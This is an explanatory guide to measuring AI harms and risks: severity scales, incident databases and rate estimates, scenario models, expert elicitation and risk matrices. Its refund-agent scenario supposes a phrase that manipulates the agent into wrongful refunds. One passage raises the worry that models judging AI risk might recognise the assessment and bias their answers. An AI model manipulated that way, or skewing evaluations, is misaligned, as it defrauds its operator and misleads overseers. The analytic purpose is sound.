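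This drop is probably an unintended result of where the thresholds were set. Saeri and colleagues originally set the catastrophic threshold for financial loss at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 a death. They raised it after pilot testing, partly because estimates already put the yearly damage from some AI risks above $10 billion. The change left a gap between levels 4 and 5, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither level.

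Some of the other matches are harder to defend. If a robot paralyses a worker for life, the harm is "minor" because nobody has died, which puts it on the same level as a leak of identifiable data about 50 people. A leak about 1,001 people is level 3, the same level as up to 99 deaths. Above level 2, the physical column is based only on the number of deaths. Reversibility appears only in the environmental column, although it matters just as much for injuries like paralysis.

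Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match. For example, they suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They think fixing this would take a separate expert study of the scale. They also suspect that some experts focused on whichever area of harm was easiest to quantify, such as financial loss.

The scale was designed to compare risks to the whole world over five years, and it suits that purpose better than it would suit a company. Almost everything in the shop's register would be level 1. If a patient of the clinics ended up in intensive care and survived, that harm would be level 2.

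### Where psychological harm fits on the scale

None of the ten columns is for psychological harm, although Saeri and colleagues wanted a scale that could cover it. At least two of their 24 risks are partly psychological. The definition of "overreliance and unsafe use" includes emotional dependence on AI systems and weaker social ties, and "loss of human agency and autonomy" includes people becoming "cognitively enfeebled".

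An expert who wanted to rate emotional dependence therefore had to use a column meant for another kind of harm. The "Toxic or malicious content" column rates how offensive or dangerous the material is, but a user can become dependent on a chatbot that is always pleasant. The rights column rates restrictions and violations of rights. In the physical column, a year of severe depression without physical injury would be level 1.

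The welfare of AI systems had no column either. Under the survey guidance, experts rating that risk had to use the human rights column and adjust it, and they confirmed in their comments that they found this difficult. The low ratings for AI welfare were so hard to interpret that Saeri and colleagues left them out of their main charts.

They also warn that people may find it easier to picture an attack than a gradual social change, and that this could have affected the ratings. A low score for a slow psychological harm might mean that experts thought it was mild, or that the rating scale had no suitable category for it.

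### AI Harmonics

One way to deal with doubtful numbers is to rely on them less. Vei and colleagues argue that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing by how much. Their method, AI Harmonics, needs only an ordinal scale, which ranks things without fixing the distances between them. The version they tested ranks the groups of people who suffer harm.

1. Collect records of AI incidents, noting the kind of harm and the groups affected.
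2. Put the groups in order of severity, from 1 for the least serious to *M* for the most serious, where *M* is the number of groups.
3. For each kind of harm *i*, calculate *f*ᵢⱼ, the share of its records that concern group *j*.
4. Plot a curve ℓᵢ. For each *k* from 0 to *M*, add up the shares of groups 1 to *k* to get the horizontal position, and use *k*/*M* as the height.
5. Take the area under the curve as the score:

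AIHᵢ = ∫₀¹ ℓᵢ(x) dx

The score lies between 0 and 1, and a higher score is supposed to mean a more urgent kind of harm.

Suppose there are three groups, and 20% of the records for some kind of harm concern group 1, 30% group 2 and 50% group 3. The curve rises from 0 to ⅓ across the first 20% of the horizontal axis, to ⅔ across the next 30%, and to 1 across the last 50%. The areas of the three strips under the curve are about 0.033, 0.150 and 0.417, which add up to 0.6.

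There is a quicker way to reach the same figure. When straight lines join the points, the area simplifies to

AIHᵢ = (average rank of the harmed groups − ½) ÷ *M*

The average rank in the example is 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.3, and (2.3 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

The shorter formula shows that the score depends only on how high the harmed groups stand, on average, in the chosen order. Vei and colleagues describe it as a measure of how concentrated harm is, by analogy with the Gini coefficient that economists use for income inequality. But the score would be 0.5 whether every record concerned group 2 or the harm fell evenly on all three groups.

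Vei and colleagues applied the method to 816 expert annotations of incidents in the AIAAIC Repository, a public collection of AI incidents and controversies. For illustration, they ordered nine groups from least to most serious: artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government, and the general public. They also calculated the lowest and highest scores that any order of the groups could produce.

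| Kind of harm | Score | Lowest and highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.13 to 0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.24 to 0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.21 to 0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.23 to 0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.19 to 0.80 |
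| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.35 to 0.67 |

Political and economic harm comes first because its records mostly concern the public and government, which rank highest in the chosen order. A score of 0.85 corresponds to an average rank of about 8.2 out of 9. The calculation does not include how badly anyone was hurt, so a record of a misleading political advert that affected the general public counts as 9, and a record of a worker's death counts as 5.

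The tie between physical and psychological harm likewise means that their victims have about the same average rank, not that the two are equally bad. Even so, the paper's abstract lists political and physical harms as needing urgent action and omits psychological harm, which has the same score as physical harm to two decimal places.

Small changes to the order of the groups have little effect on the ranking of harms. When Vei and colleagues swapped neighbouring groups at random up to five times, the new rankings still had correlations of at least 0.97 with the original. Two committees that disagree over whether investors should come above businesses could therefore still rank harms similarly. Their rankings could differ much more if they disagreed about whether the general public belonged at the top or the bottom, since a different order could change the value for political harm from 0.86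 to 0.13.

A team can also use the method with individual incidents ranked from least to most severe, without using groups. This comes closer to what the shop and the clinics need. But to rank the incidents, the team has to answer its original question of whether a broken arm is worse than two months of panic attacks.

### Why slow and psychological harms get low ratings

The explanation is partly historical. Ziosi and colleagues describe ISO/IEC Guide 51 as suited to settings where protecting "human life and physical integrity" comes first. Engineers trained on machinery and aircraft have good procedures for injuries but fewer for psychological harms such as loneliness.

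Incident forms usually have boxes for the date and what happened. Someone who has become dependent on a chatbot over eight months cannot easily fill in either. They may not consider the dependence a harm, since they chose to open the app each evening and enjoyed it. The company will hear from people who complain, but the most dependent users may be among the least likely to do so.

Causation is also harder to establish. Video of the warehouse will show the robot hitting the worker's arm. But if a chatbot user becomes depressed, they may also have lost a job, moved to a new city or have a family history of depression, and nobody can know what would have happened without the chatbot. Lonely people may well use chatbots more, so a simple comparison of heavy and light users would make the chatbot look harmful even if it had no effect.

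Vei and colleagues cite earlier research in which curators of the AI Incident Database often rated the severity of the same incident differently because the information was incomplete. Disagreement is worse for psychological harm, since much of the evidence is self-reported.

Tests before launch are usually too short to catch delayed harms. *Beyond Templates* (De Miguel Velázquez, 2025) argues that most real-world AI harms come from the way people and AI systems interact, yet safety evaluations tend to examine the model alone. A tester can check a model's reply to one alarming message in a minute, but would need months to see whether a user ends up with fewer friends.

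A company can still measure some slow harms if it plans ahead. A chatbot company could ask a sample of adult volunteers the same short set of questions about sleep, mood and time spent with other people when they sign up, and again after three and six months. It could limit daily use for a randomly chosen half of the volunteers, to separate the effect of the chatbot from the reasons people use it. It would also have to follow up with volunteers who stop answering, because they may be doing worst.

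Skill is easier to measure. Before the clinics switch the assistant on, each nurse could sort 1,000 old messages, including 100 urgent ones. The clinics could then repeat the test with a fresh set every six months. If a nurse finds 95 of the urgent messages the first time and 80 a year later, the clinics have evidence of harm before any patient has been hurt. A set with ten urgent messages would be too small, since a drop from nine to eight could easily be luck.

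### The lawsuit over Adam Raine's death

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that he had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that it had validated his suicidal thoughts (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT’s Role in California Teen’s Suicide*, 2025). The suit, *Raine v. OpenAI*, also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and includes claims of wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025).

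One allegation bears on how to rate severity. According to Fortune (2025), the family says that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them, because the company put engagement ahead of their son's safety. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds that he first used the chatbot for homework, that his use escalated over several months, and that self-harm flags on his account increased tenfold. The center advised the family's lawyers, so this is one side's account.

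If it is accurate, a reviewer who rated each conversation separately could have missed the most important fact, the tenfold rise in the person's flags over time, which is visible only when somebody looks at the account as a whole. Several moderately worrying conversations might each get a moderate score, and the average of those scores would still be moderate. A company that measures exposure in conversations should therefore still rate severity per person when the harm accumulates.

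OpenAI told Fortune that it extended its "deepest sympathies" to the family and was reviewing the filing. On the day of the lawsuit, it also published a blog post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Bloomberg Government reported that these included how ChatGPT blocks content and how easily users can reach emergency services. In the post, OpenAI said its top priority was making sure that ChatGPT "doesn't make a hard moment worse".

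In February 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI from across California and put them on hold until a trial judge was assigned, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The Superior Court of California's order (2026) lists the Raine case among them. By 1 December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On the same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

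The coordinated suits allege psychological harm as well as deaths. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) summarises claims that ChatGPT reinforced delusional beliefs and contributed to users' psychological deterioration. Some plaintiffs say they were harmed themselves, so the courts may have to judge psychological harm that did not end in a death.

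### What EU law counts as a serious incident

The EU's AI Act draws its own line between serious harm and other harm. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, an "incident or malfunctioning" of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
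- a breach of obligations in EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Unlike the five-level scale, the definition uses different thresholds for different kinds of harm. Harm to health has to be serious, while any breach of fundamental-rights obligations counts. Only harm to infrastructure has to be irreversible. Read literally, that requirement would exclude a long power cut that engineers eventually repaired in full.

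Latham & Watkins explain that Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national market surveillance authority, and that a report can lead to an investigation and corrective measures. Taylor Wessing (2025) describe this duty as the core of the EU's surveillance of AI systems already on the market. The European Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template in 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It wrote the draft before the EU postponed its requirements for high-risk systems, when the rules were due to start in August 2026.

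The definition fits some of the four cases better than others. It clearly covers a serious robot injury if the robot's AI counts as high-risk. It also covers the benefit refusal if, for example, the faulty rule breached EU law against discrimination. Loss of skill among nurses would not count until a patient was seriously harmed, and the word "indirectly" might then be enough to connect that harm to the assistant.

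Emotional dependence is the hardest harm to fit under the definition, which refers to "health" without mentioning mental health. A lawyer could reasonably argue that health includes mental health, but would still have to show that the harm was serious and that an "incident or malfunctioning" led to it. According to Hunton, the draft's examples include misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. A chatbot that works as intended while a user slowly gives up other company does not obviously fit any of these. The definition also does not explain when a harm that builds up over months becomes an incident, which matters to providers that must report incidents.

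The guidance also covers only high-risk systems. Freshfields point out that Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and that the draft does not cover this duty. The developers of the largest chatbots are therefore likely to need other guidance.

### One scale or several

The best argument for a common scale is that companies compare harms anyway. The clinics have one budget, and money they spend on preventing misfiled messages can't also go towards keeping up nurses' skills. Saeri and colleagues note that ISO 31000 advises organisations to prioritise risks by impact weighted by likelihood. This is hard when impact is measured in ten different units. Without a written comparison, the decision may depend on who argues best in the meeting or which harm is easiest to count.

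A common scale can make comparisons between harms explicit, but it can also hide them. Few people who rated a worker's paralysis as "minor" on a form would defend that judgement aloud. Vei and colleagues doubt that the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms can be meaningfully measured. Adding harms into a single total is also a problem because enough small annoyances can outweigh a death.

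A reasonable compromise is to describe each kind of harm separately but give each level the same consequence inside the company. Level 3 might mean that a senior manager has to decide before launch, whether the harm is physical, psychological or financial. Two level 3 harms then deserve the same attention from the same person, without anyone having to claim that they hurt equally. A version for an ordinary company might look like this, with each row describing the harm to one person.

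| Level | Physical | Psychological | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An injury that needs no treatment | Upset that passes within a few days | A loss the person barely notices |
| 2 | An injury that heals within a month | Distress for some weeks, with work, sleep and friendships intact | A loss that means going without something for a month |
| 3 | Hospital treatment, then full recovery | More than a month of lost sleep, work or close relationships | Missed rent or new debt |
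| 4 | Permanent disability | Lasting illness, self-harm or admission to hospital | Loss of a home |
| 5 | Death | Death by suicide | Blank |

The last box in the financial column is blank because losing money is not as bad as a death. If a financial loss leads to a death, the team can use another column. The number of people affected, the timing and the chance of undoing the harm go in separate fields, so that many mild cases don't look like one terrible case.

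People who have suffered the harms should help to write the descriptions. An evicted tenant may rank losing a home above a permanent limp, a comparison that a finance director may never have had to make.

The shop can now rate the harm from returned refunds. Losing £200 for some weeks is level 1 or 2 for most customers, but level 3 for those who needed it for the rent. The shop cannot tell which customers those are, so it should enter level 3. It should also record that the harm appears after a delay and that repayment may not undo it, and then find out how many refunds the banks send back.

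## How can anyone estimate how often an AI harm will happen?

The shop can begin with its own records, since the finance team's monthly review already covers returned payments. Suppose banks returned 12 of October's 6,000 refunds. The likelihood is then 12 a month, or 0.2% of refunds. The percentage is more useful for planning because the number of refunds varies. In January, when people send back Christmas presents and refunds reach 15,000, the shop should expect banks to return about 30.

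The clinics have less evidence. Their figure of 2% for misfiled urgent messages might come from a nurse who checked one month's 200 urgent messages and found four in the wrong place. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. If the nurse checked 2,000 urgent messages and found 40 misfiled, the range would narrow to between 1.4% and 2.7%, but the clinics would need ten months to receive that many.

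Even a harm that hasn't happened yet can be fairly likely. If the agent has made 300 refunds without paying anyone twice, the rate of double payments could still be as high as 1%. That figure is three divided by the number of uses, which gives roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval when the harm hasn't yet occurred.

Both companies can make these calculations because they have records of the harm and of the exposure. Usually nobody has both kinds of record for AI harms in the wider world.

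### What an incident count mixes together

Suppose a public database lists 100 chatbot incidents one year and 200 the next. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that such a count depends on how willing people are to report incidents, how much the systems are used, and how often each use causes harm. The count could double because journalists became more interested in chatbots, even if nothing changed for users. It could also double because twice as many people use chatbots, in which case there is twice as much harm but each user is in no more danger than before. Chatbots have become more dangerous only if the harm per use has gone up.

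Their figures for self-driving cars show how much the difference between a count and a rate can matter. Manufacturers and operators in the United States must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. The estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so although crashes nearly doubled, the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. The crash figures are fairly reliable, apart from some duplicate reports. The mileage is less reliable because the 2025 estimate relies heavily on milestones that Waymo announced on social media.

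### The two main public databases

Regulators collect reports on few AI harms, so researchers often use databases that draw mainly on the news. The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers to submit articles, which human editors review. By mid-2026 it held 1,460 incidents. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, so its contents depend a good deal on what those people read.

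The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the largely automated AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. A news service supplies clusters of articles about the same event, and language models sort them. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 "hazards", the OECD's term for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

The monitor is six times as large because it can count an event more than once and includes general articles about trends, not because it has found six times as much harm. It groups articles over a rolling four-day window, so an event that returns to the news months later, perhaps because of a lawsuit, can appear as a new incident. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, they found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case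 remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Many more harms never reach either database. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system was involved and make a record that survives. The record has to reach someone who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition. If half the cases that reached each of these six steps passed it, fewer than 2% of all cases would end up in the database.

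Because of these hurdles, an event is more likely to be recorded if it is sudden and dramatic and its victims speak English and can make themselves heard. A shocking chatbot reply that goes viral in the United States has a good chance of being recorded. A credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country probably won't be, because no single victim can afford to pursue the matter and no journalist writes about it. Many of the same obstacles make gradual psychological harm less likely to be recorded.

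A constant bias distorts a trend less than a total. If a database records 1% of cases every year, its total is a hundred times too low, but a doubling in its entries still reflects a doubling in harm. Mengesha and colleagues therefore trust comparisons between years more than absolute numbers. This works only if the bias is constant, which is doubtful for a subject that has received as much press attention as chatbots.

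### The SORT question

Mengesha and colleagues begin by making the question precise. It has four parts, with the initials SORT:

- **Subject:** who or what is at risk
- **Opportunity:** what exposes them to the harm
- **Risk event:** the harm to count
- **Timeframe:** the period over which to count it

The shop might ask, "Among refunds (subject) that the agent confirms to customers (opportunity), how many does a bank return (risk event) each month (timeframe)?" This is more useful than asking how often refunds go wrong, because two people who answer it separately should get the same number.

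The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods. Each estimate belongs to one of four tiers, depending on the evidence.

| Tier | Method | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the figure from an authoritative source | Crash reports to a regulator |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | User numbers multiplied by a share from a company report |
| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Specialists' estimate of unreported fraud |
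| 4 | Abstain | The experts cannot agree, or their range is more than a hundredfold |

The overall result is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two estimates. For example, the self-driving car result has medium confidence because the crash figures are tier 1 but the mileage is tier 2.

Finally, the analyst compares how exposure and harm per use have changed, which gives one of four trajectories.

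| | Harm per use falls | Harm per use rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rises** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falls** | Receding | Concentrating |

The label "escalating" means that urgent attention is needed, and "concentrating" means that measures should target the smaller group still exposed. If the evidence does not show the direction of both trends, the question is labelled "unclassifiable".

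### Chatbot conversations about self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to conversations in which people in the United States sought a chatbot's support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event was a conversation in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. No source gave the totals, so the researchers combined partial sources in three steps.

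1. They estimated the number of users. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users worldwide in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, roughly 18% of them in the United States. After allowing for other chatbots' share of web traffic, they estimated that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from 34 million to 243 million.
2. They multiplied by 0.15%. OpenAI had reported that this share of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.
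3. They multiplied by the share of responses that failed. From OpenAI's published evaluations they estimated a failure rate of 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October to December.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | About 4 million | About 12 million | × 3 |
| Failing responses (harm) | About 2.4 million | About 4 million | × 1.7 |
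| Failure rate (harm per exposure) | About 60% | About 33% | 1.7 ÷ 3, or about × 0.57 |

The trajectory is "mitigating" because the failure rate fell while exposure rose. This label can sound too reassuring, since there were about 1.6 million more failing responses in 2025 than in 2024.

The annual totals also don't show how the number of failing responses changed within 2025. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 a week in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). The weekly number would have climbed until July 2025 and then dropped sharply when the better models arrived. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classification cannot detect a rise and fall within one period, so a team with monthly data should use it.

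Several of the assumptions are weak. The estimate applies OpenAI's figures to every chatbot, although ChatGPT's share of users fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years. Companion chatbots that are popular with teenagers may behave differently. The estimate also treats the 0.15% as constant. Someone who has several such conversations in a week counts once, while a conversation that runs into a second week can count twice. OpenAI measured failures in what it called "challenging" conversations, so the 60% failure rate may be too high for ordinary ones. Failing responses are also only a proxy for injury, since most presumably don't lead to self-harm.

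Mengesha and colleagues allowed each harm estimate to be off by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. The estimate of 2.4 million failing responses in 2024 therefore became a range of 1.2 to 4.8 million. A simulation repeatedly drew values from these ranges and classified each draw. The final result was 58.6% mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

The 31.6% left unclassified is easy to misread. With these margins, the failure rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method treats only the difference, about 68%, as classifiable, then divides it between "mitigating" and "escalating" in proportion to those two figures. The rule is deliberately cautious. Someone who only wants to know whether the failure rate fell can use the 82%.

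Even that figure may be too cautious in one respect. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, but the harm estimates are the exposure estimates multiplied by a failure rate. If the number of users is wrong, both are wrong by the same proportion and the error cancels out. The conclusion that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends mainly on OpenAI's account of how its own models responded.

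### When the evidence cannot support a rate

Mengesha and colleagues could not classify how often facial recognition causes wrongful arrests. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two cases a year from 2022 to 2024, which is surely an undercount. Seven federal agencies had made about 60,000 searches by April 2023, but state and local police do most of the searching, and nobody systematically counts their searches. Dividing the documented arrests by the federal searches would produce a tiny, meaningless rate.

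The frequency of data breaches at large financial firms was also hard to estimate. Verizon's annual reports attributed 117 breaches to such firms in one year and 50 in the next, while the total for the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. In both years, most of the sector's breaches were at firms whose size Verizon did not know. Attacks are particularly hard to count because attackers don't announce their attempts and few people report the ones that fail.

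"Unclassifiable" is a useful result if it stops somebody from entering "rare" in a risk register when the frequency is unknown. It also shows which missing number would help most. For wrongful arrests, that would be a count of police searches.

### Breaking an unprecedented harm into steps

The shop has never lost £50,000 in wrongful refunds over a weekend, so it has no past rate to measure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how other industries deal with this problem by building a scenario, a chain of events leading from a hazard to a harm, and estimating the likelihood of each step. Touzet and colleagues point out that the capability scores behind many developers' thresholds are inputs to a risk model, not its output.

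The shop's scenario could have three steps.

| Step | Best guess | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Within a year, somebody finds a phrase that persuades the agent to make refunds it shouldn't | 30% | 15% to 60% |
| If so, that person posts the phrase where others will see it | 25% | 12.5% to 50% |
| If so, the agent makes at least 250 wrongful refunds in one weekend | 20% | 10% to 40% |

The words "if so" matter because each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. With A, B and C as the three steps, the calculation is

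P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The best guesses give 0.30 × 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.015, or 1.5% a year.

The top of each range is four times the bottom. The result is about 0.19% a year if every step's true value is at the bottom of its range, and 12%, or 64 times as high, if every one is at the top. Such extremes are unlikely when the errors are unrelated, so modellers use a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each step, multiplies the values and repeats this thousands of times. If each range has a 95% chance of containing the true value, the combined range is about 0.45% to 5%, an elevenfold spread. A fourth step with the same uncertainty would increase the spread to sixteenfold.

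Adding detail therefore has a drawback. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that smaller steps are easier to estimate and show where a control would help, but they also leave out other routes to the same harm. The shop's scenario omits a fraudster who opens 250 accounts and tells nobody about the phrase. A finance manager who was asked only how often the shop might lose £50,000 in a weekend might have allowed for that case without thinking about it.

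The same factor can also affect success at several steps. Suppose an attack has two steps and attackers succeed at each one half the time, on average. If the steps were independent, attackers would complete 25% of attacks. But suppose half the attackers have a strong AI model and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the rest have a weak model and succeed 10% of the time. The average for each step is still 50%, but attackers complete 41% of attacks.

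According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which is rarely justified. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. But ten parameters form 45 pairs, and estimating the link between each pair would add still more uncertain numbers.

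### Baselines

Murray and colleagues designed their method for larger threats, such as criminals who use AI in cyberattacks. They multiply four factors to get the expected damage in a year: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. They first use past incidents and case studies to estimate a baseline for each factor, with attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they estimate how much AI changes each factor. Fairly small increases compound, so an AI model that raised all four factors by 50% would multiply the expected damage by about five.

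Ordinary companies need baselines too. An assistant that misfiles 2% of urgent messages is an improvement if the clinics' receptionists used to misfile 3%, but if they misfiled 0.5%, its error rate is four times theirs. The clinics should measure the receptionists' error rate before they switch the assistant on, because afterwards there may be no receptionists sorting messages unaided.

Jackson and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. As attackers build AI into their work in ways outsiders can't see, it becomes harder to learn what they could do without it. Researchers may eventually have to recruit people to attempt tasks with and without AI. A scenario in which an AI system escapes human control has no baseline without AI.

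### Asking experts for probabilities

When there aren't enough records, modellers ask experts. Murray and colleagues use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Experts first make their estimates alone, so that the most confident person doesn't influence everyone else. They then discuss their differences and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set of estimates. For each quantity, experts give a lowest and a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies in the range.

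To connect the estimates to AI, the organisers show experts test tasks of increasing difficulty. They ask, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. A single scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried this on nine types of cyberattack. They approached 43 security experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of small and medium-sized businesses and demand a ransom. To cover all the scenarios, the researchers also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, make estimates while playing five different security specialists.

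The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, apparently without considering it. Another gave the same answer however capable the AI was.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. After the model multiplied everything together, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increased total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The results for "state of the art" AI describe the models of October 2025, so they are more than a year out of date.

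One test of the baseline estimates was more encouraging. Before sending an expert 12 probabilities to review, the researchers secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given. The expert objected to all three. This suggests that a specialist can catch a badly wrong number, at least in a field with plenty of past attacks to compare it with, but the test involved only one expert.

Murray and colleagues do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms, such as disruption to the labour market, where there is no clear chain of events. Saeri and colleagues surveyed experts, who estimated the probability of each level of severity over five years under two scenarios. One scenario assumed that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. This approach can cover almost any harm, but readers have less to check because a single judgement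 replaces the separate steps.

### How far to trust a scenario model

An insurer can compare its flood model with past floods. Jackson and colleagues, reporting on a workshop of 22 experts, explain that nobody can test a model of catastrophic AI risks this way, because the events haven't happened and near-misses are poorly documented. Waiting for enough disasters to test such a model would defeat its purpose.

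The totals may also be too low. A modeller can work through only a few of the ways harm might happen, and the total leaves out the rest. Murray and colleagues counted 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method in their cybersecurity example, many of them implausible, and built nine models. They also warn that their approach probably underestimates risk when rare, enormous losses make up much of the total. An estimate that is likely to be too low can still show which control would help most, but it is poor evidence that a system is safe.

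One problem with simulated experts is that a language model would be helping to judge the danger of systems like itself. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models might recognise such an assessment and give biased answers. They suggest combining automated estimates with human ones, rather than banning automated estimates, because few people understand both AI and a subject such as biological weapons.

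A team can partly check a risk model without waiting for a disaster. It can change one guess at a time to see which affects the estimate most. It can also build two models on different assumptions. Jackson and colleagues regard it as useful evidence if both models show one control preventing more damage than another, even when their totals for the damage differ. Parts of a model may also produce testable predictions. For example, one of the cyberattack scenarios implies that ransom attacks per criminal group will rise substantially once AI can reliably solve a particular set of security tasks, and Murray and colleagues expect firms that track such attacks to notice the increase.

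Touzet and colleagues warn that people tend to give too much weight to numbers, especially ones that look precise. So the shop should record where each estimate came from. The entry for returned refunds can read "12 a month, from October's bank records". The entry for the weekend fraud can read "1.5% a year, plausible range 0.45% to 5%, estimated by three members of staff". If somebody then finds a phrase that persuades the agent, the shop no longer has to guess at the first step in the scenario, and the best estimate for the year ahead rises from 1.5% to 5%.

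## How should risks be ranked, and when is a risk low enough to accept?

The online shop's risk register now has numbers in it. Banks return about 12 refunds a month, and there is roughly a 1.5% chance each year that fraudsters will take £50,000 in a weekend. If the shop has one engineer free this month, it has to choose which problem to fix first. It also has to decide how far to reduce each risk, because no control will eliminate either one.

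### The likelihood-severity matrix

Many organisations rank risks with a matrix, a grid with levels of likelihood along one side and levels of severity along the other. The team puts each risk in a cell and often multiplies the two levels to get a score. In one hypothetical matrix, each level covers values ten times as large as the level below.

| Level | Chance in a year | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% to 0.1% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
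| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 1% to 10% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 10% to 100% | $1 million to $10 million |
| 5 | Not used | $10 million to $100 million |

Suppose a company uses the matrix to compare a possible lawsuit with a possible billing error.

| | Lawsuit | Billing error |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 1.1% (level 3) | 90% (level 4) |
| Loss | $110,000 (level 3) | $90,000 (level 2) |
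| Score | 3 × 3 = 9 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Expected loss (chance × loss) | $1,210 | $81,000 |

The lawsuit gets the higher score, although the expected loss from the billing error is 67 times as large.

Rounding causes part of the problem. The lawsuit is just above the bottom of both its levels, and the billing error is just below the top of both its levels. The recorded levels don't show this, and either pair could describe an expected loss anywhere from $1,000 to $100,000.

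Multiplying the levels introduces a second error. Each level is ten times the one below, so the levels work like exponents of ten and should be added to multiply the quantities they represent. Adding gives 6 for both the lawsuit and the billing error, so someone who knows only the levels has no basis for ranking one above the other.

The multiplied score particularly underrates rare disasters. A 0.05% chance of losing $50 million is at level 1 for likelihood and level 5 for impact, so it scores 5. A 0.5% chance of losing $500,000 is at levels 2 and 3, so it scores 6 and ranks higher, even though its expected loss is a tenth as large.

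The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than 10%. When the more likely harms are also milder, as in the example, a matrix can do worse than picking at random. That pattern is probably common, since a company with frequent and severe losses has to fix the cause or close. Ziosi and colleagues cite Cox's paper when they warn that scores can give a false sense of precision, especially when people use them to compare risks in different fields or to divide a budget.

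### What a matrix can still do

A matrix has advantages for a small team. It takes an hour, and nobody has to assign a monetary value to harms such as a panic attack. It also exposes disagreement before anyone calculates a score, for example when a nurse rates a misfiled message as likely and the manager rates it as rare. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also allows matrices, and Ziosi and colleagues report that its examples include verbal ratings, such as an "unlikely" probability with a "high" impact.

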